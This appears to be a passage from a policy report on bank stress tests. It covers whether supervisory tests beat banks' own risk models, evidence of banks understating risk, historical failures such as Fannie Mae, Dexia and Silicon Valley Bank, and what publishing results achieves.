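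A supervisor could count this as a success, because the largest banks took less risk and small firms could still borrow. But some of the risky loans ended up at lenders that the Federal Reserve does not test. Feldberg and Metrick worry about a similar but larger shift from banks to nonbank financial companies. They note that risks which seemed to have left the banks before 2008 often returned to them during the crisis.

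The results also became easier to predict. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the published losses from successive tests and found that projected losses for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated. This may be because a large bank's loans do not change much in a year, and a reliable test should give similar results for similar loans. The correlation is also little help in judging whether the projected losses were too low. But if last year's results predict this year's almost exactly, investors and supervisors learn little from the new test about which banks are riskier.

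### Strong banks or a routine test?

Bowman said the 2026 results "underscore the strength of the banking system". The banks did start the test far above the minimum, so they could take large losses and still pass.

Tarullo accepts that banks are stronger but thinks the test has lost much of its force. One reason is that banks have lobbied for stable models and scenarios, and threatened to sue, because they have to hold spare capital if the buffer can jump from one year to the next. The other is that large organisations tend to settle into routines, because staff who follow established practice are safer from criticism than staff who change it. He writes that between 2018 and 2021 the Federal Reserve released more about its models, made the added risks in the scenarios less important and apparently gave up a plan to model fire sales, in which banks push prices down by selling the same assets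 at once.

Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, similarly warned in 2019 that the tests "risk becoming a compliance exercise" if they do not evolve.

Tarullo's best example comes from the pandemic. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published its usual scenario, and within weeks the real economy was worse than the scenario. The Fed's rules allowed it to demand new capital plans based on an updated scenario, but it finished the test with the old one and published the results in June, alongside a rougher analysis of three possible paths for the pandemic economy. It ran a full second test later that year but did not use it to set requirements. Randal Quarles, then vice chair for supervision, said there had not been time to start again and still meet the June deadline. Tarullo thinks there may be some truth in a more cynical explanation, that officials wanted to let banks keep paying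 dividends. He admits that an outsider cannot tell how much of the decision was habit.

The buffers are some evidence for his view. The first four rows below are Tarullo's count, and the last is a count from the Federal Reserve's 2026 list.

| Year | Banks at the 2.5% floor | Above 2.5%, up to 4% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| 2021 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| 2022 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| 2023 | 15 | 7 | 12 |
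| 2026 | 14 | 9 | 10 |

A bank at the floor has the same buffer it would have had with no stress test. Two of the 14 banks at the floor in 2026 are there only because they are new to the test. The test may still affect the other 12 by leading them to avoid assets that do badly in the scenario. But if a bank has learned which assets lose the most in the model, it may be avoiding those and taking risks that the model doesn't measure.

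For banks above the floor, the test's results have been hard to predict. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2024) lists a buffer of 9.3% for UBS's American unit, and a year later it was 5.2%. Deutsche Bank's American unit had a total requirement of 13.8% in 2023, 18.4% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* (2025). Tarullo's criticism fits the large American lenders at or near the floor much better than it fits foreign banks' US units.

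A universal pass can't settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect one, either because the banks are strong or because they have learned to prepare for the test. To tell which is true, supervisors would need to test banks against several quite different recessions, including some that the banks did not expect. Tarullo compares the 2008 crisis, which hit banks that traded mortgage securities, with the pandemic, which threatened ordinary lenders more. A bank that looks safe in one of these scenarios could be in trouble in the other.

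The rules the Federal Reserve adopted in September 2026 go a little way in this direction. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the worse one will count (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*). But from 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results, which it expects to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements. With averaging, UBS's buffer would have fallen to about 7.3% in 2025 instead of 5.2%. The board approved the changes by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Governor Michael Barr voted against them, warning that the test would lose credibility and no longer properly measure whether the largest banks had enough capital.

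Tarullo proposes separating the test from the capital requirement. Regulators would raise the fixed buffer for large banks to make up for losing the variable one, and supervisors could then try frightening scenarios without every result costing some bank money. He leans towards this reluctantly, because banks and senior officials would probably put less effort into a test with no direct consequences.

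The 2026 test was an accidental trial of part of this idea, since its results could not affect any bank's capital requirement. The Federal Reserve could have tried a more unusual test without raising those requirements, but it used nearly the same models as the year before and a single recession of similar severity. It had a reason to leave the models alone while the public was commenting on them, and one year is limited evidence.

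## Do supervisors' tests work better than firms' own?

The most direct test would compare the results of a bank's own stress test and its supervisor's with what later happened to the bank. That is rarely possible, because the recession in the scenario almost never happens. Researchers have therefore studied smaller estimates that banks make routinely, such as the chance that a borrower will default within a year, or the most that a trading desk is likely to lose in a day. These can be checked against outcomes within a year. Regulators also use them to decide how much capital a bank needs, so the bank has a motive to keep the estimates low.

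### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital that took effect in Germany in 2007, let large banks replace fixed risk weights with their own models. For each corporate borrower, the bank estimated the probability of default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a risk weight, so a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve every model before a bank could use it, and banks had to check their models each year against actual defaults.

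Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined 1,603 German banks. Only 45 chose to use their own risk models, but they made about half of the loans in the sample. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, which created a natural experiment. Two of these banks could lend to the same borrower in the same year, with one bank's risk estimate already determining its capital requirement while the other's portfolio still awaited approval. The two estimates should have been about the same, but on average the estimate was 22–29% lower when it determined capital, which cut the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5–17.5%.

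The loans under approved models were no safer. Losses on them and the interest rates banks charged were both similar or higher, so the people pricing the loans seem to have recognised risks that the capital models understated. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, they would have needed €34.7bn more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

The 2009 recession might explain some of this bias, since it surprised nearly everyone. But the bias did not appear in the same banks' estimates for loans still awaiting approval, and it lasted until the data ended in 2012.

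Banks also don't seem to have gone back and lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system. The worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues say they are not describing outright fraud. A large bank may have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and the people who build them make many choices that could reasonably go either way. If most of those choices favour the bank, the overall estimate can be badly wrong, even though a supervisor would struggle to object to any single choice.

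Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They used syndicated loans, which several banks share, to compare different banks' estimates for the same loan in the same quarter. Their data cover 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported default probabilities up to one percentage point lower, a difference that could change risk-weighted assets by a third for a typical loan.

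Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and still found a link between low capital and low risk estimates, which suggests that the link isn't just due to optimistic banks seeing less risk everywhere and therefore holding less capital. The link was strongest for loans to private companies, where outsiders have the least information to check the estimates against. Low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged.

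Much of the disagreement between banks may come from ordinary error rather than motives like these. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks and also found wide differences, but only a few banks' default estimates were systematically high or low. Ordinary error is a weaker argument for supervisory models than such motives are, because supervisors can make ordinary errors too.

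The evidence on trading is the easiest to interpret. Banks report a figure called value at risk, often at the 99% level, which the bank expects its losses to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter. This is true however much risk the bank takes, because an accurate figure will be larger for a bank that takes more risk.

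In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted these breaches at some of the largest American, European and Canadian institutions from 2002 to 2013. The average over the whole period was 0.54 a quarter, close to what it should have been, but the quarterly average rose from 0.09 before the crisis to 1.52 in 2007–2009, then fell to 0.15 afterwards. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. This link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so the banks' figures were least reliable in a crisis, when supervisors particularly needed them.

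Regulators set capital for trading risk at three times the figure a bank reported, and raised the multiple to as much as four if the bank had too many breaches in a year. But this penalty came later, and might not come at all if markets stayed calm, so a bank that was short of capital might choose to understate its risk anyway. Consistent with this, banks that had just crossed the line into the penalty zone, and so had less left to lose, had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below the line. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative modelling methods.

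### How European banks changed their stress test models

These studies are about everyday capital rules, and a bank might behave differently in a stress test that supervisors watch closely. In the EU, banks run the stress test themselves under heavy supervision. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU body that coordinates bank regulation, gives them a scenario and a common method, but each bank projects its losses with its own models. Supervisors then question the projections and compare them with results from their own "challenger" model.

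Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, worked out how the banks' models had changed between the 2014 and 2016 tests. They did not have the models themselves. But the EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan, scenario and year, so they could estimate how each bank's losses responded to growth, unemployment and inflation. This gave them an approximate model for each bank in each test. They could then separate the effect of a new model from the effects of new loans and a new scenario:

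Effect of model change = losses from the 2016 model − losses from the 2014 model, using the 2016 scenario and loans for both

Niepmann and Stebunovs found that banks changed their models between the 2014 and 2016 EU stress tests in ways that lowered their projected losses. The banks that the new scenario would have hurt most gained most from these changes. For example, a bank's old model might project losses of €10bn in the 2014 scenario and €13bn in the 2016 one. If the bank reported €10.5bn in 2016, its new model would have removed €2.5bn of the losses. In their summary, *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests* (2018), Niepmann and Stebunovs estimate that total projected losses would have been about 28% higher if the banks had kept their 2014 models. For the ten banks that gained most, the reduction was worth an average of 15% of their core capital.

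When the EBA released the results, banks with favourable model changes saw their shares rise more than other banks' shares, but the cost of insuring their debt against default also rose more. Investors apparently expected supervisors to require less capital of these banks, which is good for shareholders and bad for the banks' lenders. If investors had thought the banks' loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper.

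Some evidence points the other way. The average gain across all banks was only 1.7% of core capital, so at most banks the changes must have been small or unfavourable to the bank. The models' overall accuracy stayed about the same and may have improved slightly. The models of weakly capitalised banks improved the most, possibly because supervisors examined them more closely. Niepmann and Stebunovs also infer the banks' motives from a pattern in about 50 banks, using rough copies of the models. Still, there is no reason for honest improvements to a model to be largest where the new scenario hurts most.

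### When the tested firm pays the tester

A firm could instead pay an outsider to test it. Organisations that issue bonds do this when they pay a credit rating agency, such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's, to estimate how likely a bond is to default. From the 1970s, US regulators wrote ratings from approved agencies into their rules, and many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so a top rating was worth a lot to the issuer.

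Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave their top rating to huge numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. A small number of investment banks created most of these securities, so each bank was a valuable customer that could take its business to a rival agency. The agencies also explained their models to issuers and commented on drafts, so an issuer could adjust a bundle of mortgages until it just qualified for the rating it wanted.

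But issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings proved much more reliable. Thousands of companies issue corporate bonds, so no single customer mattered as much, and the agencies had decades of defaults to learn from. Payment by issuers seems to have done the most damage where a few large customers were selling a new product with a short record, conditions that also exist in frontier AI.

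### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The strongest evidence against supervisory tests comes from American housing. Congress created the companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support the mortgage market by buying mortgages from lenders and guaranteeing them for investors. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans.

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO wrote the loss model and most of the scenario itself, so this was a supervisory test in the strict sense. The test took almost ten years to develop and came into force in 2002. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) recalls that observers then called it "state of the art". Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded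 that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

Based on their reported figures, both companies passed in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government found them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5bn.

OFHEO estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In the older data, a borrower with a down payment of less than 10% was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, that borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Frame and colleagues ran the published equations with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so any remaining error came from the model. The model predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5%, but the actual rate reached 2.5% in 2008.

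They then used three versions of the model to repeat OFHEO's stress test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the companies' main business. Whatever the stress test showed, the companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed.

| Version of the model | Projected net loss at the time of the takeover | When the loss first exceeded 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
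| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with credit scores, local unemployment and other data added | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

The original model first showed a problem in the quarter the companies collapsed. Re-estimating it would have given OFHEO three more quarters of warning. The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices rose by 2% over the first two and a half years and then fell 11% from their peak, while the real drop was 18%. Using the real path of prices and the best model, Frame and colleagues found that the companies were already short of capital in the third quarter of 2006, two years before they failed.

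The law required OFHEO to disclose the whole test, and OFHEO had published every equation and parameter as part of a formal rule. Frame and colleagues suggest that this made any important change slow and cumbersome, which may explain why OFHEO didn't update the model.

A better model would not have fixed all of the test's problems. The test covered only loans that the companies already had, and more than half of those that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Even with the best model and actual house prices, the test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. If OFHEO had forced the companies to raise capital quickly in 2007, it would also have made mortgages harder to get just as house prices were falling.

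Freddie Mac's capital requirement under the stress test stayed below 2% from 2003 to 2007, while its fixed minimum was between 3% and 4.5%. The test, whose models took ten years to build, therefore never required Freddie Mac to hold additional capital.

### Irish banks, Dexia and the review of 2014

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and found that seven were short of capital by a total of €3.5bn. Ireland's two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. The test did not include Anglo Irish Bank, which turned out to be the country's most expensive bank failure. Four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses.

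The Irish central bank then ran its own test and hired the American firm BlackRock to estimate the losses on the banks' loans. In March 2011 it announced that four banks needed €24bn. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland accounted for €18.5bn of this, eight months after supervisors had found that they needed nothing.

The newly created EBA ran the next European test in July 2011. Eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5bn. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, finished the severe scenario with a capital ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the 5% pass mark. Less than three months later, the French and Belgian governments had to break it up.

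In both tests the banks calculated their own losses from their own valuations of their loans, and national supervisors checked the work. Neither scenario included a default by a euro-area government, which was investors' biggest worry. A bank with plenty of capital on paper can also run out of cash. Dexia had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and got into trouble when its lenders stopped renewing it. Niepmann and Stebunovs mention the criticism that the worst banks did best in the 2011 test. Europe also had no common fund for failed banks, which by Judge's argument about backstops would make a soft test likely.

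In 2014 the European Central Bank was about to become the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks, and it had good reason to find their bad loans before it took responsibility for them. Its examiners first conducted an asset quality review, checking loan files and the value of loans and collateral. They reduced the value of the banks' assets by €48bn and reclassified a further €136bn of loans and other exposures as non-performing. The banks then went through the stress test. According to Treasury & Risk (2016), 24 banks failed to keep their capital ratio above the pass marks of 8% in the baseline and 5.5% in the severe scenario, with a total shortfall of €24.6bn.

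The shortfall found in 2014 was about ten times that of 2011. The banks, scenario and pass marks were different, so the increase does not measure how much stricter the test had become. In *Back-testing European stress tests* (2017), Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara checked the 2014 projections by estimating the banks' loss models and then entering what the economy actually did. Niepmann and Stebunovs summarise the results as showing that the tests were informative and that the projected losses were not biased in favour of banks of a particular size or ownership type.

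The banks still used their own loss models in 2014, so a supervisor can apparently improve a firm-run test a great deal just by checking the data that goes into it. But the improvement may not last, because the model changes that Niepmann and Stebunovs describe came only two years later.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It invested much of the new deposits in long-term government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were very low.

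A bond loses value when interest rates rise, because investors can then buy new bonds that pay more. Take a ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays $1.50 a year. If the market rate rises from 1.5% to 4%, the bond is worth:

$1.50 × 8.11 + $100 × 0.676 = about $80

At 4%, 8.11 is the value today of $1 a year for ten years, and 0.676 is the value today of $1 paid in ten years. The owner has lost a fifth of the investment, even though the borrower is certain to repay.

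By the end of 2022, SVB had about $15bn of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, compared with about $16bn of equity. The rules let it leave these losses out of its capital ratio, which was around 12%. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21bn of other bonds at a loss of $1.8bn. The next day its customers, most of whom had far more in their accounts than the government insured, withdrew $42bn. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

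SVB had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. Banks of its size took it only every two years, and the Federal Reserve gave growing banks time to prepare, so SVB's first test would have been in 2024.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) probably would have passed an earlier stress test. In the Federal Reserve's severe recession scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. Falling rates make existing bonds more valuable, so SVB's largest risk would have looked like a strength. The Federal Reserve added an experimental shock with rising rates in 2023, but applied it only to the trading businesses of the eight largest and most complex banks. Its 2015 test had included rapidly rising rates, in the milder "adverse" scenario that Congress later made optional.

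The capital rules may also have discouraged banks from dealing with the problem. Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery (2026) studied how American banks managed their bonds as interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023 in *Underwater*. Banks with large exposures bought fewer and shorter-term bonds, but they rarely sold the ones they had. They avoided selling at a loss, especially if they could leave unrealized losses out of their regulatory capital. Keeping the bonds protected those banks' capital ratios but left them at risk.

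### Which conditions mattered

A supervisor's mistake affects the results of every firm in the test, while a bank that misjudges its own risk affects mainly its own result. OFHEO's mistake affected both of the companies it was responsible for. Having the supervisor model losses instead of the firms therefore removes one kind of error but makes it more important that the supervisor's model is right.

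Independence probably makes it easier for a supervisor to run a strict stress test, but it doesn't ensure that the supervisor will choose to. One argument for using bank stress tests as a model for AI is that they worked because independent central banks ran them. The contrast between the Federal Reserve and OFHEO, a small agency inside the housing department, fits this argument, as does the improvement in the European test when the European Central Bank got involved. But the European Central Bank also introduced the asset review that year, which could account for most of the improvement. The Federal Reserve was just as independent in 2022, when it was using scenarios that missed SVB's main risk. An independent supervisor may also have its own reasons to skew a result. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite work by Bird and co-authors, who found that the Federal Reserve seemed to adjust projected capital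 ratios upwards for large banks and downwards for poorly capitalised ones.

The case for verified data is stronger, mainly because of Ireland. Supervisors' assessment of the same two banks changed by €18.5bn in eight months, after outsiders had examined the loans. The economy also got worse in that time, but probably not by enough to explain the whole change. Fannie Mae is another example. In 2005 OFHEO made it correct its accounts, and the corrected figures showed that it had been below its minimum capital requirement in 2002 and 2003, when it had appeared to meet it.

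Several different scenarios would have been more useful for testing SVB and Dexia than one very severe one. A deeper recession with even lower interest rates would have made SVB's bonds look even better, and Dexia needed a test of whether its lenders would stay. Money and Banking's *Are European stress tests stressful enough* argues more generally that banks should be tested against extreme shocks, not just moderate ones. Frame and colleagues are more cautious, because a scenario severe enough to ensure that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could never fail might cost more than it was worth.

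Updating is the condition whose effect has been measured most clearly, because Frame and colleagues could rerun the test with and without it. Re-estimating OFHEO's model each quarter cut its forecasting errors during the housing crash by about half. Most of the remaining improvement came from adding local house prices and unemployment.

A test can't find a problem in a bank that doesn't take it, so coverage matters. SVB and Anglo Irish Bank show that a size threshold or a list of participants can leave out the bank that most needs testing. SVB also grew so fast that rules written for a bank of its former size were out of date within two years.

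No one can say precisely how much each condition contributes, because there are only a handful of cases and most of the failures lacked several conditions at once.

### Have banks gamed the tests?

A more optimistic view is that banks have not gamed stress tests much. Its supporters can point out that large banks have failed the tests, that supervisors have made them cut payouts or raise capital, and that supervisors rejected Citigroup's 2014 capital plan even though the bank met the quantitative requirements. The gaming that researchers have found in the American tests looks fairly minor. For example, Cornett and colleagues found that tested banks paid out less to shareholders than other banks in the quarter before a test and more in other quarters.

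The European evidence makes this hard to accept as a general claim. Ten banks reduced their projected losses by an average of 15% of their core capital, in a test where supervisors were checking the projections against a supervisory model. The German and American studies of default estimates and the work on trading risk concern ordinary capital rules, so they don't directly contradict the claim. But they make the European result easier to believe, because they show banks underestimating risk in other settings where a lower estimate reduces the capital they must hold.

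The claim is more plausible for the Federal Reserve's test, in which banks supply the data but do not control the loss model. Niepmann and Stebunovs think that using the same model for every bank probably leaves much less room for manipulation. The lack of evidence of gaming is still only mildly reassuring, because if a bank had moved into risks that the model misses, researchers would have trouble spotting it until a severe recession. Citigroup failed the test in 2014, but one bank's failure to game one test doesn't show that banks can't do it.

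Banks game a stress test differently when the supervisor runs the loss model. European banks, which used their own loss models, could improve their results by changing the equations, while American banks have to change their loans and investments. That is more expensive, and it sometimes makes the bank safer.

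## What does publishing each firm's result achieve?

Publishing stress test results is a rare exception to the usual secrecy of bank supervision. According to Feldberg and Metrick, American rules forbid banks from sharing examination results with outsiders, and examiners go public only when they begin formal enforcement over a serious problem. This secrecy helps bankers and supervisors talk openly.

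If investors learn that one bank is weaker than another, they can demand a higher return for funding the weaker one. A bank that expects this has a reason to raise capital before the results come out. Publication also puts pressure on the supervisor, because everyone can see the mistake if a bank collapses soon after passing. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, count both pressures among the benefits and call them market discipline and supervisory discipline.

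### What investors learned in 2009

Economists usually look for new information with an event study. They estimate how a bank's shares normally move with a market index, then check whether the shares moved by more or less than that when the news arrived. Suppose a bank's shares normally rise 1.2% when the index rises 1%. If the index rises 2% around the announcement and the shares rise 5%, the abnormal return is:

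5% − (1.2 × 2%) = 2.6%

*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) did this for 18 of the 19 firms in the 2009 test, excluding GMAC because it had no publicly traded shares. It estimated the normal relationship from the year ending in June 2007, before the crisis, and measured abnormal returns over three trading days around each of four events.

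| Event in 2009 | Banks later found short of capital | Banks with enough capital |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury announces the test, 9–11 February | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Treasury and Bernanke explain what will happen to weak banks, 23–25 February | 24.6% | 1.9% |
| Federal Reserve publishes its method, 23–27 April | −3.9% | 3.2% |
| Federal Reserve publishes the results, 6–8 May | 12.8% | 3.1% |

The figures are simple averages. The April ones are unreliable, because the sign for the weaker banks reverses if larger banks count for more.

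In late February the Treasury set out the terms on which it would supply capital, and Bernanke told Congress that the government would not use the test as a reason to nationalise banks. This was good news mainly for the owners of banks that were likely to need help. Nine of the ten weaker banks were listed, and their shares jumped, while shares in the other banks barely moved. This happened more than two months before the results were published, so investors had evidently already worked out which banks were weak.

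The rise in May is harder to explain, since the Federal Reserve had just told these banks that they were short of capital. Investors had probably feared worse, as forecasters had expected a total shortfall of $100–200bn and the announced total was about $75bn. To check this, Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's jump in February to estimate the shortfall investors expected. Among banks with the same expected shortfall, those with a larger announced shortfall had lower returns in May. Without adjusting for expectations, the announced shortfalls explained almost none of the difference between banks' returns.

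They conclude that investors knew which banks were short of capital but not by how much. Morgan (2011), in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, goes further, arguing that the test quelled the panic by revealing the size of the shortfalls. That is a large claim to base on 18 banks and an indirect measure of what investors expected. The researchers also all worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the test.

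The largest reaction in the table came in February and was unrelated to any bank's result. That week, the cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt against default also fell by roughly 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points relative to the other banks. Lenders gained little from the terms the Treasury was offering shareholders, so Peristiani and colleagues infer that at least part of the fall reflected relief about nationalisation. Investors seem to have cared more about what the government would do with a bad result than about the result itself.

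### Later tests

An ordinary event study averages share price movements, so it can miss a lot of news. If one bank's shares rise 3% on its result and another's fall 3%, the average is zero, the same as if investors had learned nothing. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) therefore measured the size of each movement and ignored its direction. Share prices always move a little, so the researchers compared these movements with those in an ordinary period.

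Over nine disclosure dates from 2009 to 2015, the abnormal return of a tested bank averaged 2.75%, up or down. The movements were larger than usual on all nine dates, and significantly so on seven. Trading volume also rose. Banks with more debt relative to their market value, and those that had lost more in the financial crisis, tended to move further, as one would expect if the test gave investors information about risk. The cost of insuring banks' debt moved significantly only in 2009.

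Flannery and colleagues also looked at large banks that had not taken the test. Their shares moved by 2.38%, nearly as much as those of the tested banks. The untested banks' shares that moved most were those that usually rose and fell with the tested banks' shares, so much of the news was probably about banking in general. This is useful to investors, but not quite the same as helping them tell weak banks from strong ones.

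These findings seem to conflict with Glasserman and Tangirala's evidence that a bank's projected losses had become easy to predict from one year to the next. Both could be right, because the Federal Reserve's announcements in those years also showed whether a bank could pay the dividend it wanted, and investors might have reacted to that even if they had guessed the losses.

In *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance*, Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues (2020) compared how the shares of passing and failing banks moved on the day results were published. Across twelve American and European tests between 2010 and 2018, passing banks' shares gained an average of 0.5%, while failing banks' shares lost 1.74%. Only 31 of the 392 results were failures, so the figure for failing banks is fairly uncertain. The ECB (2022) found a similar pattern in its own data, where a projected capital ratio one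 percentage point higher was associated with an abnormal return 0.34 points higher.

The average tested bank gained 0.33% in value on results day, after losing 0.21% when the authorities announced the test. Ahnert and colleagues could not distinguish the combined effect from zero. So publication doesn't seem to make banks more valuable overall, although it does change which banks investors prefer.

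Publishing more data does not necessarily make investors more confident. The European test of 2010 came with 149 items of data and the 2011 test with about 3,200. Yet Candelon and Sy, who compared American and European tests from 2009 to 2013 in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (2015), found that the 2011 test was the only European one with a significant negative market reaction. They suggest that how authorities govern a test can matter more to investors than how much data they release. Dexia passed the 2011 test with more than twice the required ratio, so investors had some reason to doubt it.

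### Repairs, and checks on the supervisor

Publication may have most of its effect before the results appear. Ahnert and colleagues built a model that used public information, such as a bank's spare capital and bad loans, to predict which banks would fail a stress test. In tests they had not used to build the model, it correctly identified 139 of 142 passes and 6 of 8 failures. Banks predicted to fail raised unusually large amounts of capital in the 180 days before the results, while those predicted to pass did not. Investors' bets against the shares of likely failures in the United States also rose by 27% between the announcement of a test and its results.

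This is probably the best evidence that tests make banks fix their weaknesses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publication. A bank that fails also faces limits on its dividends, and Ahnert and colleagues accept that banks may have been preparing for those limits. In 2009 banks faced both kinds of pressure. According to Euromoney's *European banking stress test fails to reassure*, banks were raising capital within minutes of the results, but they also had a deadline and a Treasury offer they wanted to avoid.

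Publication also lets outsiders check the supervisor. Niepmann and Stebunovs needed the EBA's bank-by-bank figures for their study, and Frame and colleagues needed OFHEO's published equations to rerun the Fannie Mae test. A single industry-wide total would have been useless for either study. But the Fannie Mae study appeared seven years after the companies failed, and it is hard to show that any supervisor has run a stricter test for fear of such scrutiny.

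Publication mattered more in 2009 because supervisors had lost the public's trust. Til Schuermann, in a paper for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), points out that the existing capital rules had failed to separate fragile banks from healthy ones, so people doubted that supervisors could do it. Simply announcing that the banks were sound would have relied on the trust that supervisors had lost.

### When silence saves more banks

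*Stress tests and information disclosure*, by Goldstein and Leitner, argues for publishing less. In the paper's model, banks have a kind of insurance against turning out to be weak, because investors don't know which banks are weak. Disclosure can destroy that insurance, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. The paper concludes that a supervisor should disclose nothing in normal times and only part of what it knows in bad times.

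A simple example shows the logic. Take 100 banks, half of them good and half weak. Each must raise 1 (say, $1bn) from investors to survive, and investors will not pay more than they think a bank is worth. Suppose a good bank is worth 1.4 and a weak one 0.8. If the supervisor says nothing, investors cannot tell the banks apart and value each at the average:

(1.4 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1.1

If the supervisor doesn't publish the results, investors can't tell good banks from weak ones, so they value them all equally and all 100 survive. This lowers the value of each good bank by 0.3. If the supervisor publishes the results, investors value the 50 weak banks at 0.8, and those banks fail.

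Now suppose times are bad and a weak bank is worth only 0.4. The average drops to 0.9, so silence sinks every bank, including the good ones. Publishing the results saves the 50 good banks. But the supervisor can save more by publishing only a list of banks that passed and putting some weak ones on it. If the list contains the 50 good banks and 33 of the weak ones, the average value of a bank on it is:

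(50 × 1.4 + 33 × 0.4) ÷ 83 = 1.002

All 83 survive, and only the 17 that the supervisor left off the list fail. The limit is two thirds of the weak banks. If the list includes a share *x* of them, the average is at least 1 only when:

(1.4 + 0.4*x*) ÷ (1 + *x*) ≥ 1, or *x* ≤ 2/3

Investors who understand the rule lose nothing on average, because they pay about 1 for banks worth about 1. But they have to trust the supervisor to stop at 33 weak banks. With 40 on the list, the average falls to 0.96 and all 90 banks fail. The list is worthless even if investors only suspect that the supervisor has added a few extra banks as a favour. The early European tests look a bit like a list with too many weak banks on it.

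The example also assumes that weak banks are worth saving. A nearly insolvent bank may gamble with its depositors' money or keep lending to borrowers who are unlikely to repay, in which case closing it early might be better for everyone except its owners.

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) argues that a government with more fiscal room can disclose more, because it can contain the runs that bad news might cause. In the bad-times example, full disclosure leaves 50 weak banks short by 0.6 each, so rescuing them all costs 30. If the supervisor publishes nothing, all 100 banks are short by 0.1 each, and rescuing them costs 10. By paying the additional 20, the government lets investors learn which banks are good and fund them at their full value. A government that doesn't have 30 to spend may be wise to disclose less. Judge gives a similar explanation of why the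 Treasury's backstop made such frank results possible in 2009.

### Side effects of publication

Publication can also cause harm. Heitz (2021) lists the problems that Goldstein and Sapra identify, which include runs, the loss of risk sharing, the release of commercial secrets and less private research into banks. Less private research could hurt supervisors too, because if analysts copy the official figures, share prices stop containing independent information about which banks are in trouble. Publication can also distort lending, since a bank might favour loans that do well in the test even where other loans are better.

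Flannery and colleagues looked for several of these effects and found little sign of them. More analysts followed the tested banks after disclosure began, and their forecasts were no less accurate. Banks did not reduce their lending to one another or significantly change their mix of loans. But nearly all of these tests took place in calm years, and the data covered only broad categories of loans, so a bank could move from risky business borrowers to safe ones without the change showing up. Acharya, Berger and Roman did find a shift of that kind, although the cause may have been the capital requirement rather than publication.

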